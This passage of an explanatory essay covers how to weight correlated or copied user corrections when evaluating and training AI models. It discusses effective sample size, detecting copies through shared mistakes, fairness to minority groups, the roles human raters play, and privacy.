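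*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) found an even stronger effect in a test of emotionally expressive writing in several languages, with three annotators and 290 items. Annotator identity accounted for 22.1% of the total variation in the ratings, and the systems being compared accounted for 0.7%. Claude 3 Haiku came first, fourth or last depending on which annotator the researchers left out. They calculated that 27 annotators would make the results reliable by a conventional standard, but that no number of extra sentences would do so with only three annotators.

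The information needed to cluster Chatbot Arena votes by user exists, but Lee's calculation clustered them by prompt. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) reports that in one public set of Arena votes, only 115 of 13,383 users had made at least 25 comparisons. Those 115 people wrote an average of 59 different prompts each, and one wrote 380. Clustering by prompt would treat that person's votes on different prompts as unrelated.

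Repeated verdicts from automated judges are far more correlated than people's verdicts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge the same items ten times each. On one test set, ρ was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones. If a model reads the log and decides which corrections are valid, running it ten times therefore adds little evidence beyond the first run.

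None of these studies measures how strongly people agree because they saw the same post, so they don't give a value of ρ for the viral group. They do support a ρ of around 0.1 for repeated votes by one person, at least when people judge stories.

### A range instead of one number

Since the viral group's ρ is a guess, the developer should repeat the calculation with other values. The developer should also vary ρ for the unconnected users, who may share something that the log doesn't show, such as a broken update on the same day. The table varies one group's ρ at a time and keeps precision weighting throughout.

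| Assumed ρ | n_eff if this applies to the viral users | n_eff if this applies to the "unconnected" users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,001 | 2,021 |
| 0.001 | 2,668 | 688 |
| 0.01 | 2,096 | 116 |
| 0.05 | 2,021 | 41 |
| 0.2 | 2,006 | 26 |

Once ρ among the viral users exceeds about 0.01, its exact value hardly matters, because the group has already lost most of its weight. The correlation among users who seem unconnected affects the result much more. A value of 0.01 would be too small to notice in most logs, yet it would remove 94% of the evidence.

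Choosing weights with the wrong ρ also makes the average less reliable. A developer who didn't know about the post would give all 4,001 users equal weight and report an n_eff of 4,001. If the true ρ among the viral users is 0.05, the equally weighted average is worth only 78.5 independent corrections.

When the developer wants the probability that an answer is faulty, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model over an effective sample size. In this model each cluster has its own probability of flagging an answer, and ρ determines how much these probabilities vary. In the earlier example of ten flags with ρ = 0.1, the beta-binomial model multiplies the odds of a fault by about 101. The effective sample size gave about 86, which is close and errs on the side of caution. Under the beta-binomial model, the first flag multiplies the odds by 2.33, as an independent flag would, but the tenth multiplies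 them by only 1.31.

### Finding copies through shared mistakes

The integration is easy to spot, but accounts that copy one another may not be. Agreement alone is weak evidence of copying, because careful people agree whenever they are right. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava, 2009) showed that shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying. There are many ways to get a fact wrong, so two sources are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

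Suppose each of two accounts is right 80% of the time, and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. Suppose also that a copier copies 80% of its answers and works out the rest alone. The chances for a single question are then:

| Outcome | If independent | If one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the right answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | × 1.2 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | × 40 |
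| They give different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | × 0.2 |

If the accounts agree on nine of ten questions and all nine shared answers are right, the odds of copying hardly change (1.2⁹ × 0.2 = 1.03). If three of the nine are wrong, the odds rise by a factor of about 39,000.

This requires knowing which answers are wrong. The method first treats the majority answers as provisionally correct, estimates who copies whom, reduces the weight of probable copies, and takes the majority again. It repeats this until the answers stop changing. A false claim that five sites have copied can therefore lose to a true one that two sites found independently. The researchers tested the method on data such as online bookshops' lists of authors. Applying it to corrections is a proposal.

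The method works best on corrections that contain text. If forty users replace a function name with the same nonexistent name, they probably had one source. Thumbs-down clicks are much less informative, because with only one possible wrong answer, a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 4 instead of 40. The simple version also assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, but people often share a misconception without having been in contact. Forty users who "correct" Australia's capital to Sydney may have made the same mistake independently, in which case their agreement shows only that the misconception is common.

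### Checks that need new data

Even with a log that contains no copies, a developer can't detect a taste that all its users share or learn what the silent users think. The developer in the example could show randomly chosen users a short and a long answer and ask which they prefer. By Lee's rule of thumb, this takes about 2.63/δ² independent votes, where δ is the distance from an even split, so a 45% share requires about 1,050 votes, the same as the 55% share earlier. Where usefulness matters as well as taste, the developer also needs expert judgements or later outcomes.

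The ninth step is to check whether the result holds after removing any one organisation, post or day. A larger cluster can't substitute for several independent ones, since at ρ = 0.05 no number of users from one viral post can provide as much evidence as 20 independent users. In the example, only two clusters contain a majority for shorter answers, so the change fails this step.

If it had passed, the developer would give short answers to a random half of users and compare the halves, using one value per user. If colleagues share settings or work on the same documents, the developer should randomise whole organisations instead. The test also needs a fixed end date or a statistical method that allows for checking the results repeatedly.

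### Repetition that is worth keeping

Large software projects receive many duplicate bug reports. *Duplicate Bug Reports Considered Harmful … Really?* (Bettenburg, Premraj and colleagues, 2008) surveyed developers and found that few considered duplicates a serious problem. A second report often contained details that the first lacked, which helped developers fix the bug faster. The paper proposed merging duplicates so that the extra information stays available.

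This is a good reason not to delete copies, but it doesn't require counting them. In the third step, a developer can merge 500 reports of a crash into one entry and keep all 500 descriptions. The words in a correction are often more useful than its contribution to a total. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a large model to improve criticised answers from real conversations, it resolved the user's complaint in 70% of cases without the feedback and in 89% with it. A smaller model improved from 26% to 53%. Another model judged whether each complaint was resolved, and its judgments agreed only weakly with human checks on these conversations. Feedback also helped both models on artificial errors, where agreement was much better.

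Repeated ratings can also show how consistent a person is. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes one annotator who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. It suggests repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items to identify unreliable annotators.

### Is the adjustment worth the trouble?

Some ecologists think the fear of pseudoreplication does more harm than pseudoreplication itself. Oksanen (2001), in *Logic of Experiments in Ecology*, called it a "pseudoissue". He argued that running an experiment at the right scale matters more than replicating it, since others can repeat it later in other places. If a theory makes a firm prediction about all lakes, one treated lake and one untreated lake can test it, unless the predicted effect is so weak that chance could explain the result.

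He is clearly right about some corrections. If one user shows that an assistant deletes files without asking, and the developer can reproduce it, nobody needs an effective sample size to know the fault exists. But most training on feedback concerns weaker effects, such as whether 45% or 55% of users want shorter answers. Chance and clustering can easily explain differences of that size.

A more practical objection is that the adjustment may change very little. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which an annotator had given the same answer two scores at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by probable cause. They calculated the average gap in each category twice, first weighting every case equally and then weighting every annotator equally. The average changed by less than one point in every category, but the average over all 44 cases fell from 35.0 to 33.2.

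Weighting by person changes an average only if prolific people differ from the rest. In that data they differed little within each category, whereas in the example the integration differs from the unconnected users by 55 points. A developer can check whether weighting matters by calculating the average both ways, which takes a few minutes. Even if the two averages agree, the interval may still be far too narrow.

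### Minorities and organised groups

Discounting correlated corrections has a political downside because it reduces some users' influence on the system. The viral users are half of the people in the log, but precision weighting gives them less than 1% of the weight. Suppose instead that an update stops an assistant from working with screen readers, and a forum for blind users asks its members to complain. Their 500 corrections would all be true, but they would arrive together, in similar words, from a small part of the user base, and so would show every sign of a coordinated attack.

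The discount is appropriate for estimating how common the problem is, since 500 complaints from one forum are weak evidence about users in general. It does not justify doubting that the problem exists or calling it minor. The developer should test the assistant with a screen reader, which would confirm the fault regardless of the number of complaints. Reporting results for each affected group alongside the overall average would also reveal a severe problem for 2% of users that a slight improvement for everyone else could hide.

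Weighting annotators by reliability can suppress some people's views in a less obvious way. In one data set on harmful requests, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators rated harm about 13 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Keeping only the consistent annotators would therefore have made the verdicts stricter as well as less noisy.

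Sometimes the developer can avoid choosing between groups. Fradkin and colleagues simulated users with different tastes and told a model what each one liked. By their estimates of people's tastes, its answers beat the same model's ordinary answers 68% of the time, but they collected no new votes, so the true gain is uncertain. In the example, a setting for answer length might satisfy both sides better than any default. Giving each group the answer it prefers would be a poor solution for questions of fact, because it would leave some people misinformed.

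### Evidence or votes

All of this treats a correction as evidence about something, such as the quality of an answer or the wishes of a population. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this is only one of three roles that human ratings can play:

- Extension: raters apply the developer's own standards to cases the developer has no time to judge. The developer can overrule them freely.
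- Evidence: raters supply independent information about facts, or about what a community believes.
- Authority: raters help decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the public. Their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees.

A copied correction adds little evidence, but it can still count fully as a vote, just as a citizen who votes as a newspaper recommends still has one vote. If the corrections in the example are votes, each user should count once, however many others they agree with and wherever they got the idea. Without the integration, which isn't a person, 2,700 of the 4,000 users (67.5%) want shorter answers. That is a clear majority for a change that the weighted evidence doesn't support.

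Coyne thinks people who give ratings gain such authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer has agreed, at least implicitly, to be bound by their ratings. People who chose to send corrections after reading a viral post meet neither condition. Inviting randomly chosen users would come much closer, and the solicited ratings in the eighth step could serve as both evidence and votes.

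He mainly recommends separating the questions and choosing a role for each. Whether a medical answer states the right dose is a matter of evidence, regardless of what most users think. The people who will hear bad news should have some say in how bluntly the assistant delivers it. A thumbs-down can mean that the user objects to the facts or to the tone, which is another reason to ask users what was wrong.

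### The cost in privacy

To count users, a service has to recognise them. The second step requires a record of who complained, when, about what, and which other complaints they had already seen. For some services, that record would reveal health problems or an employer's secrets.

Much of the calculation needs less data than this. To count each user once, a developer can replace names with random codes, keep a running total for each code and cluster, and delete the individual records. The developer can also estimate ρ from totals, because the variance within and between users depends only on each user's count, sum and sum of squares. Detecting copies takes more data because it involves comparing what particular accounts submitted, and linking accounts under common control may require network addresses or the timing of votes.

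Deleting the codes every month would protect users better, but a persistent complainer would then look like a new person each month. Users who refuse tracking cause a similar problem. If the developer treats each of their corrections as a new user's, anyone who wants extra influence has a reason to refuse tracking too. If the developer ignores their corrections, the log leaves out the people who care most about privacy. As a compromise, the developer could put all untracked corrections in a separate group, assume a cautious value of ρ for it, and use random invitations to find out whether these users want something different.
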